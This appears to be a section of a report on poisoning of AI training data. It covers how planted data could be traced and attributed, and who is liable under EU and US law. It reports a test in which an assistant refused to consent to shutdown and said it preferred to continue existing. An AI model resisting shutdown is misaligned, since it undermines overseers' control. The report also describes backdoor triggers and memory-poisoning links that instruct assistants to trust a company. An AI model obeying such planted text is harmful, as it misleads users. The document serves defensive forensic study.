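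### Has training-data poisoning harmed anyone?

None of these cases is a confirmed example of malicious training-data poisoning that injured someone. Tay offended people but was shut down within a day. The hot dog page and bixonimania were tests. Microsoft found real commercial attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, but these targeted the application layer, and their effect on buyers is unknown. Poison Fountain is a deliberate attack on training data with no measured effect so far.

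How reassuring is this? That depends on how many harmful attacks would ever come to light. Someone would have to notice the harm, connect it to the model, find the planted data, and show that it was deliberate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 30% of the time once the previous one has succeeded:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008

Fewer than one harmful attack in 100 would then be confirmed. If each attack independently has a probability d of being confirmed, the probability that none of n attacks is confirmed is (1 − d)ⁿ.

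| Chance of confirming each attack | No confirmed case after 10 attacks | No confirmed case after 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |

Detection is poor, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. If investigators confirmed half of all harmful attacks, ten attacks would almost certainly produce at least one confirmed case, but if they confirmed only 1%, even 100 attacks could easily produce none.

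An empty record of poisoning attacks is always evidence, even if only slight, that there have been fewer attacks, because the record would certainly be empty if there had been none. Anyone who believes that poisoning is widespread needs another reason to think so. Laboratory experiments show that it is possible and often cheap, but they can't show how many people have tried it.

The known cases are also a poor guide to the typical delay. A list made at the end of 2026 can include attacks from early 2024 only if they surfaced in under three years, so it leaves out slower ones. Most of the cases with firm dates were unusually easy to recognise, in ways a competent attacker would avoid: the people responsible announced what they had done, the chatbot misbehaved in public, or the planted words were too strange to have come from anywhere else.

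## Can a harmful output be traced to the data that caused it?

A harmful output can sometimes be traced to the data that caused it. If a retrieved document caused a wrong answer, an investigator with good logs can often find the document within minutes. Researchers have also traced errors in small models to poisoned training records with high accuracy. Attempts to trace false facts that large language models learned in pre-training have had poor results so far. In every case, the investigator first has to ask whether any poisoning occurred.

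### Is the error poisoning at all?

Most systematic errors probably have innocent causes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A hospital notices that its model misses tumours mainly in one group of patients, and this pattern is 20 times likelier if someone poisoned the data than if nobody did. To get the odds of poisoning, we multiply the original odds, 1 to 999, by 20:

20 × 1/999 ≈ 0.02

Odds of 0.02 to 1 are a probability of about 2%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 systematic errors, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are innocent. If the pattern appears in 40% of the malicious errors and 2% of the innocent ones, it appears in 40 malicious errors and 1,998 innocent ones, so about 2% of the errors with the pattern are malicious.

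These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of malicious errors. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| How much likelier the evidence is under poisoning | If 1 in 1,000 errors is malicious | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 100 times | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The last column might suit a hospital that has just caught an employee altering records. For most organisations, a suspicious pattern is reason to investigate but does not establish the cause. The hospital should stop relying on the model for that group of patients regardless, because missed tumours are equally dangerous whatever caused them.

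A more specific test can raise the probability a lot. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) split a model's training data into two groups and made the model "forget" each group in turn. An ordinary mistake depends on training data of all kinds, so forgetting either group should change it. A planted error should survive when the model forgets only innocent records. In trials on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes, the test never wrongly reported poisoning.

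With no false alarms in 2,500 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.12%. If the test also detects nearly all real poisoning, a positive result multiplies the odds of poisoning by at least 800. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 then rises to at least 44%, or 94% when combined with the suspicious pattern, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. But Shan and colleagues tested classifiers of images and malicious software, not language models. They also warn that an attacker could design an error that makes the tool wrongly identify an innocent supplier as the source.

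### Did a document cause it, or the weights?

If the application uses retrieval, the investigator can switch it off and ask the question again. If the wrong answer disappears, a retrieved document probably caused it. If it remains, the fault is probably in the weights. This test might have shown whether chatbots had learned about bixonimania in training or looked it up, although a false page can reach a chatbot both ways.

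A good log lists the passages that the application gave the model. The investigator removes each passage in turn and asks again to see whether the harmful output disappears. This can fail if two passages make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination avoids this problem. With five passages, that takes 2⁵ = 32 runs, or about a minute at two seconds each. In practice it takes longer, because a model's answers vary and each run has to be repeated.

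Fifty passages can be combined in about a million billion ways, too many to test, so a program has to estimate which passages mattered. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools for tracing an answer to the text a model was given, including RAGForensics, RAGOrigin, TracLLM and AttnTrace. Removing passages and asking the model again doesn't require access to the weights, so the operator of an application can do it even with the largest commercial models.

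### Searching the training data for matching text

If the fault is in the weights, the easiest first step is to search the training data for text that matches the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute that publishes its training data. The largest of these models has 32 billion weights and was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

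The tool is fast because its builders sorted the data in advance. They listed every position in the text and put the positions in order of the words that follow, as in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and discards the other half. About 40 such steps are enough for trillions of entries. The program then processes an answer as follows:

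1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer stretches with unusual words, about 23 of them for an answer of typical length.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole question and answer.

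The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on a rented server with 40 terabytes of disk. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the top document relevant 63.3% of the time. Relevance doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the results as evidence that it did. The same sentence may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model may have learned the claim from a page that words it differently.

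A search like this works best when the fault has distinctive wording, as "vegetative electron microscopy" does. Small changes to the text can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool performed much worse than a method designed to handle such changes. The search can fail in the same way when a model gives a wrong dose but words it differently from the training data. If a model acquired a preference from number sequences generated by another model, the data contain no matching text.

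### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training record were missing. The obvious way to find out is to remove the record and train again, but nobody can do that for billions of records. The formula makes the estimate from the finished model instead. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it essentially like this:

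I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is the training record, and θ stands for the finished model's weights.
- f(θ) is the behaviour under investigation, such as the probability that the model gives the wrong dose. ∇f(θ) is a list of how fast f changes as each weight changes.
- L(z, θ) is the model's error on the record, and ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that error changes with each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers that describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the record's push on the weights into the distance they would move. Where other records hold a weight firmly in place, it moves very little.
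- The small ᵀ means that we multiply the matching numbers in two lists and add up the results.

Removing the record from a set of N changes f by about −I(z)/N.

The earlier model with two weights shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. Its weight b should be 0, but k planted records pull it towards −d while m honest ones hold it back, so training ends at b = −dk/(k + m). Here f is simply b, so ∇f = 1. For a planted record, ∇L = 2(b + d) = 2dm/(k + m). With w held fixed as before, H = 2(k + m)/N. The estimated change in b from removing one planted record is therefore

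(1/N) × N/(2(k + m)) × 2dm/(k + m) = dm/(k + m)²

With 250 planted records, 250 clean ones and d = 20 mg, the formula estimates that removing one planted record would change the result by 0.02 mg. This is close to the 0.02004 mg change that retraining without the record would produce. But the planted records together cause an error of 10 mg, while the 250 separate estimates add up to only 5 mg. The formula falls short because it doesn't account for the fact that removing a planted record has a larger effect once others have been removed.

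The result is worse for a rare trigger. When m is 0, the formula gives every planted record a score of exactly zero. That is correct, because the other 249 would keep b at −d if one were removed, but it is useless to an investigator who wants to find all 250. A real network doesn't fit its data exactly, so the scores won't be exactly zero, but they can still be too small to stand out.

### How accurate are they?

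Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three influence methods against actual retraining in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They removed the sentences that linked two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a second model without those sentences. For the facts that only the original model got right, they checked whether each method ranked the removed sentences highly.

The methods did well on one grammatical pattern, which appeared in up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connected, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top results mentioned only one of them. Those sentences may have influenced the model, but they wouldn't help someone looking for a planted claim.

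These were small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which the documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time. An investigator could read all 500 documents and still miss the right one. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

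The ranking also depends on f, the investigator's measure of the bad behaviour, so two investigators with the same model and training data could suspect different records. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examined this with a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. Some of the harmless training examples contained the same trigger as the poisoned ones, so a method that only looked for the trigger would have flagged them too.

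Speed has improved more clearly than accuracy. The main computational burden is calculating and storing ∇L for every training record. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a compressed version instead. In a test on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, it needed 334 gibibytes of storage and scored all the examples against 1,000 outputs in under four minutes. An older method needed 1,815 gibibytes and 18 minutes, and was less accurate.

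In a small check, Li and colleagues also removed single records and retrained the model. The correlation between their estimated ranking of the records' influence and the ranking found by retraining was about 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from the effects of changing whole subsets of the data. On models of up to 1.38 billion weights, it was more than ten times faster than the best earlier method.

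Li and colleagues have not yet tested their method on pre-training data. If storage grows in proportion to the number of documents, the results for the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take up about 300 terabytes, which a large developer could afford. Computing those results would cost far more because it would require a pass through the entire training set. Even then, a correlation of 0.40 is too weak to justify accusing anyone.

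### Removing groups of records

Planted records work as a group, so Shan and colleagues built a tool that searches for groups. It estimates how each record affects the model's weights and sorts the records into two clusters. It then trains the model briefly to remove one cluster's influence, which takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the tool rules out that cluster. It splits the remaining records and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more.

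In one experiment with small photographs, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer a probability of about 91%. That probability rose to about 98% after the model unlearned a clean cluster of training data, and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned the poisoned cluster.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned records. It took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on a single graphics processor. The largest dataset had 2.6 million pictures of faces. Influence functions scored less than 69% on both measures when tested on the small photographs. On a larger collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

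Even at this accuracy, the tool flags some clean records. In the experiment on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures, the attacker had poisoned about 128,000. The tool was right about 99.1% of the pictures it flagged, so it wrongly flagged roughly 1,150.

The tool has not been shown to work on language models. The backdoor attacks on images poisoned 10% of the data, while the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model made up less than 0.004% of its training text. Clustering may not separate such a small group from the rest.

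The most direct way to confirm the cause is to retrain the model without the suspect records and see whether the error disappears. Developers should repeat the test several times because training is partly random. For a large model, each run costs about as much as the original training, so a developer would probably repeat only the fine-tuning or use a smaller model.

An error can persist after the suspect records are removed even if those records helped cause it. In *Under the Influence*, the Wikipedia model could recall about 660 of the facts that its data covered well. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences linking the two things in each fact, the model lost only 261 of these facts. It could infer some of the others from related text, and the filter had probably missed some sentences.

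All these methods also assume that the attacker added or changed data. Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead delete records, and that researchers have hardly studied this. If someone removes every warning about a drug interaction from a training set, there is no planted record to find.

### Tracing fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data are easier to search because there are far fewer records. Gao and colleagues designed a tool called CodeTracer for models that complete a programmer's code. It starts from a report of one unsafe completion:

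1. A separate language model describes the flaw in a form that ignores variable names and layout.
2. An encoder finds the training files with the most similar code.
3. The language model compares each of those files with the description and decides whether it contains the same flaw.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on ten attacks, using CodeGen models. Most of the attacks hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The researchers report that the tool was highly accurate and flagged few clean files, even when attackers tried to evade it. A low rate of false positives is essential at these proportions, because wrongly flagging just one clean file in 1,000 would produce 80 false positives, four times the number of poisoned files.

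*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also reports near-perfect results on fine-tuning data, using a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of which were poisoned with a backdoor. A method based on the model's internal activity found almost all the poisoned examples, while ordinary influence methods did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The test was easier than most real searches would be, because the set was small and contained 250 poisoned examples.

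CodeTracer looks for training files that resemble the bad output. It would probably miss the cause of the *Terminator* model's behaviour, because none of that model's training examples showed the murderous goals. It also assumes the model was clean before fine-tuning, so it can't trace a fault that was already in a downloaded model.

### A developer traces its own model

A developer with the weights and the training data can investigate behaviour that outsiders can only guess about. Anthropic did this with an assistant that objected to being shut down. When a user in a test said that an experiment was over and asked the assistant to consent to being switched off, it refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing.

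Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to find the training passages that contributed most to this reply. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top result was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they have to leave. Another was about a man close to death in a desert. The top passages had little wording in common with the reply but shared the theme of wanting to survive. The researchers concluded that this kind of behaviour mostly imitates characters and descriptions in the training text and does not come from sophisticated planning.

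The same search on a model with 810 million weights gave very different results. The top passages were about colonial bishops and Israeli coalition politics, and shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". An outside investigator who could study only a small copy of a model might blame irrelevant records.

This case didn't involve poisoning, and the explanation is plausible but unproven. The assistant had been fine-tuned, while the influence calculations used models that had only been pre-trained. The researchers could search only part of the training data, and they didn't retrain a model without the passages to see if the objection disappeared. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so removing only the text about Hal might have made little difference.

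### What disappears during the delay

Each method depends on material that an organisation may have no reason to keep for years.

| Method | What the investigator needs | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a retrieved answer | The log and the documents as they were that day | Logs expire, and owners edit or delete documents |
| Text search | The complete training data | The developer overwrites an old snapshot, or pages vanish from the web |
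| Influence functions | The training data and the exact weights | The developer retires the model, or another company changes it |
| Removing groups of records | The data, the weights and the training program | Any of the above, or the old software stops working |
| Methods that follow the course of training | Intermediate copies of the model and often the order of the data | The developer deletes them to save space |

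Downloading the data again is a poor substitute for keeping a copy. In the dosing example, a new download would contain only the corrected pages. Public archives such as Common Crawl preserve some old versions, but not the pages that companies collect with their own crawlers. Carlini and colleagues found that image datasets also lose many of their original files within a few years.

If developers saved 1,000 copies of a model during training, an investigator can find roughly when a fault appeared with about ten tests, by testing the middle copy, discarding half, and repeating. This assumes that the fault stays once it appears. The search can also point to the wrong training stage. Lai and colleagues planted a backdoor through fine-tuning, but comparing copies would have pointed to the later reinforcement learning stage, where all the data were clean.

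Tracing a harmful output is harder when another company has modified the model. If a hospital supplier fine-tunes a downloaded model, the original developer has the pre-training data and the supplier has the fine-tuning data, so neither can test the full set without the other's cooperation. Grosse and colleagues left extending influence functions to pre-training and fine-tuning combined for future research. Some developers also merge models by averaging their weights, and the merged model has no single training history to examine.

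### Federated learning

Tracing is hardest when nobody ever had all the training data. In federated learning among hospitals, for example, each hospital trains the shared model on its own patients' data and sends a central server only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model, and starts another round.

The server can't search the training text or calculate a record's influence because it has no records. At best, it can identify which hospital sent a harmful update, and that hospital then has to search its own data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, a method for identifying the participants who sent harmful updates. It starts after someone has found an input that the finished model misclassifies. Jia and colleagues prove that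 FLForensics can distinguish malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five standard datasets.

Gao and colleagues note that such methods typically assume that the server stored information from every participant during training. Whether this is practical depends on the model's size. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together for 500 rounds, producing 10,000 updates. For an image model with 100 million weights, at four bytes per weight, the updates take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. For a language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, they take up 140 terabytes. If the server kept only the averages, investigators can't recover the separate updates. Some systems also encrypt updates so that the server can read only their total, which protects patients' privacy but hides which hospital sent which update.

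A children's hospital or a cancer centre treats different patients than other hospitals do, so its updates may look unusual even when they aren't malicious. Jia and colleagues found that defences used during training often do poorly when participants' data differ widely or when many participants are malicious.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European privacy law may restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that would reveal a poisoning campaign. MEDLEY, their untested system for comparing models, could identify a hospital worth investigating without moving any records, but it could also mistake real differences in a hospital's patients for signs of poisoning.

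## Can anyone establish who planted the data and who is liable?

Investigators can sometimes establish who planted false data, usually from website records, account logs or payments rather than from the model. Liability is a separate question. An injured patient, for example, may be able to win damages from the company that sold the AI system even if nobody identifies the attacker.

In the dosing example, suppose investigators trace the wrong dose to an edited web page. They know which data caused the harm, but they still have to find out who made the edit, and the wording of the page probably won't help. A court deciding on compensation would need different facts, such as whether the assistant was unsafe and which companies made and sold it.

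A chatbot repeating a claim from a Russian website doesn't prove that Russia poisoned the chatbot, though headlines often treat the two as the same finding. The website may have copied the claim from somewhere else, or published it for human readers.

### Connecting a person to the data

Investigators look for records that link planted material to something easier to identify, such as an account, a server or a bank card.

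| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Which account made a change, and when | Anyone can open an account under a false name |
| Domain registration | When someone registered a website, and sometimes who | Owners can hide their names, and domains change hands |
| Access log | Which login altered a record, and from which address | The attacker may have used a colleague's password |
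| Payments | Who paid for a server or a group of workers | A middleman may have paid on behalf of an unknown client |

Copying between sites makes all of these records less useful. A model may learn a false story from a site whose owner copied it from another site, which took it from a social media post that no longer exists. The oldest archived copy may not be the original, because an archive holds only the pages a crawler saved. An attacker can also imitate someone else's habits, for example by writing in clumsy machine-translated English to make a foreign group look responsible.

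Intent is even harder to prove. Suppose four websites publish the same wrong dose. One is run by an attacker, one by a spammer who generates medical articles to sell adverts, one by a protester who wants to spoil AI training data, and one by a pharmacist who misread a table. All four could publish identical text with the same effect on a model.

Better evidence of intent usually comes from outside the text. Messages or contracts may describe the plan, as the leaked files from Russia's Social Design Agency did. An account that keeps restoring an error after editors correct it is more suspicious than one that makes the error once. Some planted text, however, is itself evidence of intent. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for 250 documents to contain the same meaningless phrase followed by gibberish, and the links that Microsoft found contained explicit instructions for assistants to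 remember a company as a trusted source.

NATO has published a framework for attributing influence operations that combines technical evidence, such as shared servers, with behaviour and political context. It includes levels of confidence and a spectrum of state responsibility, which is useful because a government may order an operation, pay for it, or merely tolerate it.

### How VIGINUM identified the Pravda network's operators

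The French agency VIGINUM identified the company behind the Pravda network without examining any AI model. Its two-part report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes an investigation that began with the network's French site. That site shared its server address, page code and external links with four others aimed at readers of German, Polish, Spanish and English.

The five sites also shared a browser-tab icon with 41 sites for Russian speakers, mostly in Ukraine. The servers for those 41 sites had similar addresses, so the investigators tried all 255 addresses in one range and found the French site's real address there. Address records then led them to 147 older sites, the earliest from March 2013, which brought the total to 193.

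VIGINUM checked archived copies of the sites to find out who ran them. Some had the logo of TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies gave an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, whom company records connected to TigerWeb. Both the logo and the address had since disappeared from the live sites, so this evidence survived only in the archives.

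The registration dates also pointed to a single operator. Twenty-five of the domains were registered on one day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and another 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the connection with TigerWeb through the company's logo on archived pages from two of the sites and an online review from one of the sites about ordering a news aggregator from TigerWeb.

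This is strong evidence about who built and maintained the network, but not about who wanted it built. VIGINUM wrote that any client behind TigerWeb was "not known at this stage". It noted similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. For example, both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018 and then expanded again. VIGINUM treated a link between the two networks as a hypothesis.

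The EU went further when it imposed sanctions on Shevchenko and TigerWeb in July 2025. The text prepared for that decision, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2025), held Shevchenko responsible for supporting policies attributable to the Russian government. Its stated reasons are that Shevchenko founded TigerWeb and that the company runs the network. They don't identify a client, an order or a payment, although governments may have evidence they don't publish. They also don't mention AI, so they don't show whether the operators meant to poison chatbots.

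The method worked because the operators ran a large public network and reused its parts. A person who makes a single edit leaves much less evidence. VIGINUM found one such edit from December 2023, in which a Wikipedia user added two links from the French Pravda site to an article about military operations in the Red Sea. The edit history shows the account name and the exact change, but not whether the user worked for the network or believed what it published.

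### Does the threat of exposure deter attackers?

Hershkovitz argues that defenders can't deter a dormant attack because they don't know it exists until it activates, so they can't warn the attacker or punish anyone beforehand. When it activates, the failure looks like ordinary drift, and the attacker can plausibly deny responsibility. Hershkovitz concludes that governments should assume some systems are already compromised and prepare to keep operating anyway.

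The Pravda case can test only part of this argument, because the network's sites were public and active. VIGINUM could expose the operators without waiting for a model to give a wrong answer. Early attribution is therefore possible when the planting is visible. It would be much harder if a hospital employee slipped false scans into a private dataset.

The case also shows that identifying an operator may not be enough to stop it. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reported that the sites were still republishing content from banned Russian outlets in April 2026, nine months after the sanctions and more than two years after VIGINUM's report. DFRLab says sanctions have had little impact on such organisations' work. The network might have grown even faster without the sanctions, but there is no way to check.

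Hershkovitz's argument is too strong if it means that only attacks detected in advance can be deterred. Burglars don't expect the police to know about a burglary beforehand, but they may still worry about getting caught later. As a rough rule, punishment deters a rational attacker if

pC > G

where p is the chance of identification and punishment, C is the cost of the punishment to the attacker, and G is the expected gain. If p is 1%, the punishment has to cost more than 100 times the gain. For TigerWeb, p turned out to be high but C seems to have been low. Dormant attacks mainly reduce p, particularly if the evidence disappears during the delay. Keeping records for longer could raise it again, even for attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

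### Who has to pay?

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, including software, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The new rules apply from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules, according to National Law Review.

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult with an AI model because the company holds most of the evidence. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe’s product liability rules adopted* explains that a court can order disclosure if the claim is plausible. The court will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively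 difficult, the injured person may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The claimant doesn't have to prove poisoning. A model that misses tumours in one group of patients could be defective whether the fault came from an attacker or an honest mistake. If a product is defective, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim.

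Several parties could share responsibility for the wrong dose:

| Party | Possible basis for a claim in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Intentional harm under national law | Someone has to identify the attacker, who may be abroad |
| Data supplier | Contract or negligence | The Directive doesn't treat information as a product |
| Model developer | Maker of a defective component | The Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially |
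| Vendor of the assistant | Manufacturer of the finished product | The vendor may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Treated as a manufacturer after a substantial change | The parties may dispute whether the change was substantial |
| Hospital or doctor | Negligence under national law | A careful doctor might also have trusted the answer |

A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though some countries may exclude this defence. It could matter in poisoning cases because a vendor could point out that no scanner reliably finds an unknown backdoor. A claimant could reply that poisoning was a well-known risk and that testing on patients with weak kidneys would have revealed the wrong dose. That reply is stronger when the poisoned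 data contains a false fact about a common medicine than when it plants a secret trigger.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a company that pays compensation can seek to recover money from others who are liable. Tracing the fault then matters, even though the patient may not need it. A vendor that blames the model's developer has to show that the fault was already in the weights and didn't come from the vendor's own fine-tuning or documents.

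The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A borrower who pays too much because of a poisoned lending model would have to rely on other laws.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software or its output counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product.

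A company that sells training data could compare itself to the publisher. A patient could instead compare a dosing assistant to a chart, because people use both as tools. The patient could also sue the hospital or doctor for malpractice, which generally requires proof that the care fell below the accepted standard. Contracts between the companies may then determine who ultimately pays.

### What records must companies keep?

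The EU AI Act has rules on poisoning and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring and credit assessment. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. The Act's preamble also lists data poisoning among the cyberattacks that providers should guard against.

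These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

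Once the rules apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws may require a different period.

Six months is short compared with the estimated detection times for the eight hypothetical attacks on health care. Only the scheduling attack, at three to six months, would probably surface before its first logs expired. The estimate for the organ allocation attack was three to five years.

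The logs would still be useful if the fault were continuing, because investigators would have the most recent six months. But they might contain few examples, since a question that comes up once every 100 days would appear only about twice. If someone had already deleted the planted document, the logs might contain none. The minimum also does little to specify what a log must contain. A log could record that the assistant answered a question at 10:42 without recording which passages it retrieved.

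Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documents much longer, for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists technical documentation, records of the quality management system and the provider's declaration that the system complies with EU law among these documents. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation covers the system's purpose, its version and the other software it works with. It must also include, where relevant, a general description of the training data and where they came from.

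Investigators might learn where to look from a description of the training data, such as a note that the developer collected medical web pages in spring 2028. But they would need the original training set to search for a false dose, and neither Article 18 nor the six-month rule requires the provider to keep it.

The AI Act and the product liability rules also leave a gap between them. Under the liability rules, a court can presume a defect if a company refuses to hand over evidence it has, but a company that has lawfully deleted its logs after six months may have nothing to hand over. The claimant would then have to argue that the case was too technically complex to prove in the normal way.

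### How long does a victim have to sue?

Product Law Perspective (2026) sets out three time limits in the new EU liability rules. An injured person has three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the person has already started proceedings. That limit rises to 25 years if the injury itself took so long to appear that the person could not sue in time.

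The dates below are invented and assume that the patient could not reasonably have learned the cause before investigators found it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | A vendor puts a high-risk medical assistant on the EU market |
| March 2029 | The assistant gives a wrong dose and a patient gets worse |
| September 2029 | The six-month minimum for keeping the log ends |
| March 2032 | Investigators connect the injury to a defect in the assistant |
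| March 2035 | The patient's three years to sue run out |
| January 2039 | The ten-year limit on liability ends, as does the duty to keep technical documents |
| January 2054 | The 25-year limit ends, for injuries that were slow to appear |

In this example the patient can still sue, but the most useful log may have disappeared two and a half years before anyone knew it was needed. If investigators found the cause in 2040, the patient would probably be too late, because the 25-year limit is for injuries that are slow to emerge. This patient became ill at once, even though the cause was hidden. Kidney damage that a drug causes slowly and without symptoms would fit the 25-year limit better.

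Under the Directive, substantially modifying a product restarts the ten-year limit on liability for the modified version. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, so a company that retrains its assistant every year could remain liable for longer. Lawyers may disagree about which updates are substantial.

The 1985 rules also have a ten-year limit, but without the extension for slow injuries. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes a case about whether this limit violates the right to an effective remedy for people whose illness develops gradually. The case also concerns whether the three-year period can start when the illness stabilises, instead of when the person should have known about it. The outcome could affect people injured by AI systems sold before December 2026.

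Regulators also face deadlines. For the systems it supervises directly, the European Commission's AI Office must impose any fine within five years of the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, within five years of its end. The date of discovery doesn't affect the deadline.

US deadlines for suing vary by state and type of claim. Many states apply a discovery rule, which starts the clock when the injured person knew, or reasonably should have known, about the injury and its cause. This may happen before the person knows that anyone was at fault. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran learned that an antibiotic had probably damaged his hearing, but found out more than two years later that the treatment might have been negligent. The Supreme Court ruled that the two-year limit for claims against the federal government had started when he learned the cause, so his claim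 was too late. A patient who knows that a wrong dose caused an injury could also miss the deadline if nobody suspects the AI system until later.

New York's special malpractice rule for missed cancers gives patients two and a half years to sue after discovering the mistake and its harm, but no more than seven years after the mistake itself. The seven-year limit would cover most of the estimated detection times for poisoned medical systems, but not a fault hidden for a decade. Some states also set a final deadline for product claims, such as ten years from the first sale, which can expire before the injury is discovered.

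### Does privacy law hinder investigations?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al.) argues that privacy law can protect an attacker. Its main example is a hypothetical attack in which fake patients describe scripted symptoms to doctors. The attacker recruits 200 to 500 people over 12 to 18 months and pays each $100 to $400, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. The appointments take place and the bills are accurate, so ordinary fraud checks may find nothing wrong.

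A hospital would have to compare the records of many patients and look for similar stories to spot the pattern. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, and the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restrict such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues call this a paradox, because the hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify the search, which is the only way to get that evidence. Laws against discrimination also prevent a hospital from simply refusing patients whose visits look suspicious.

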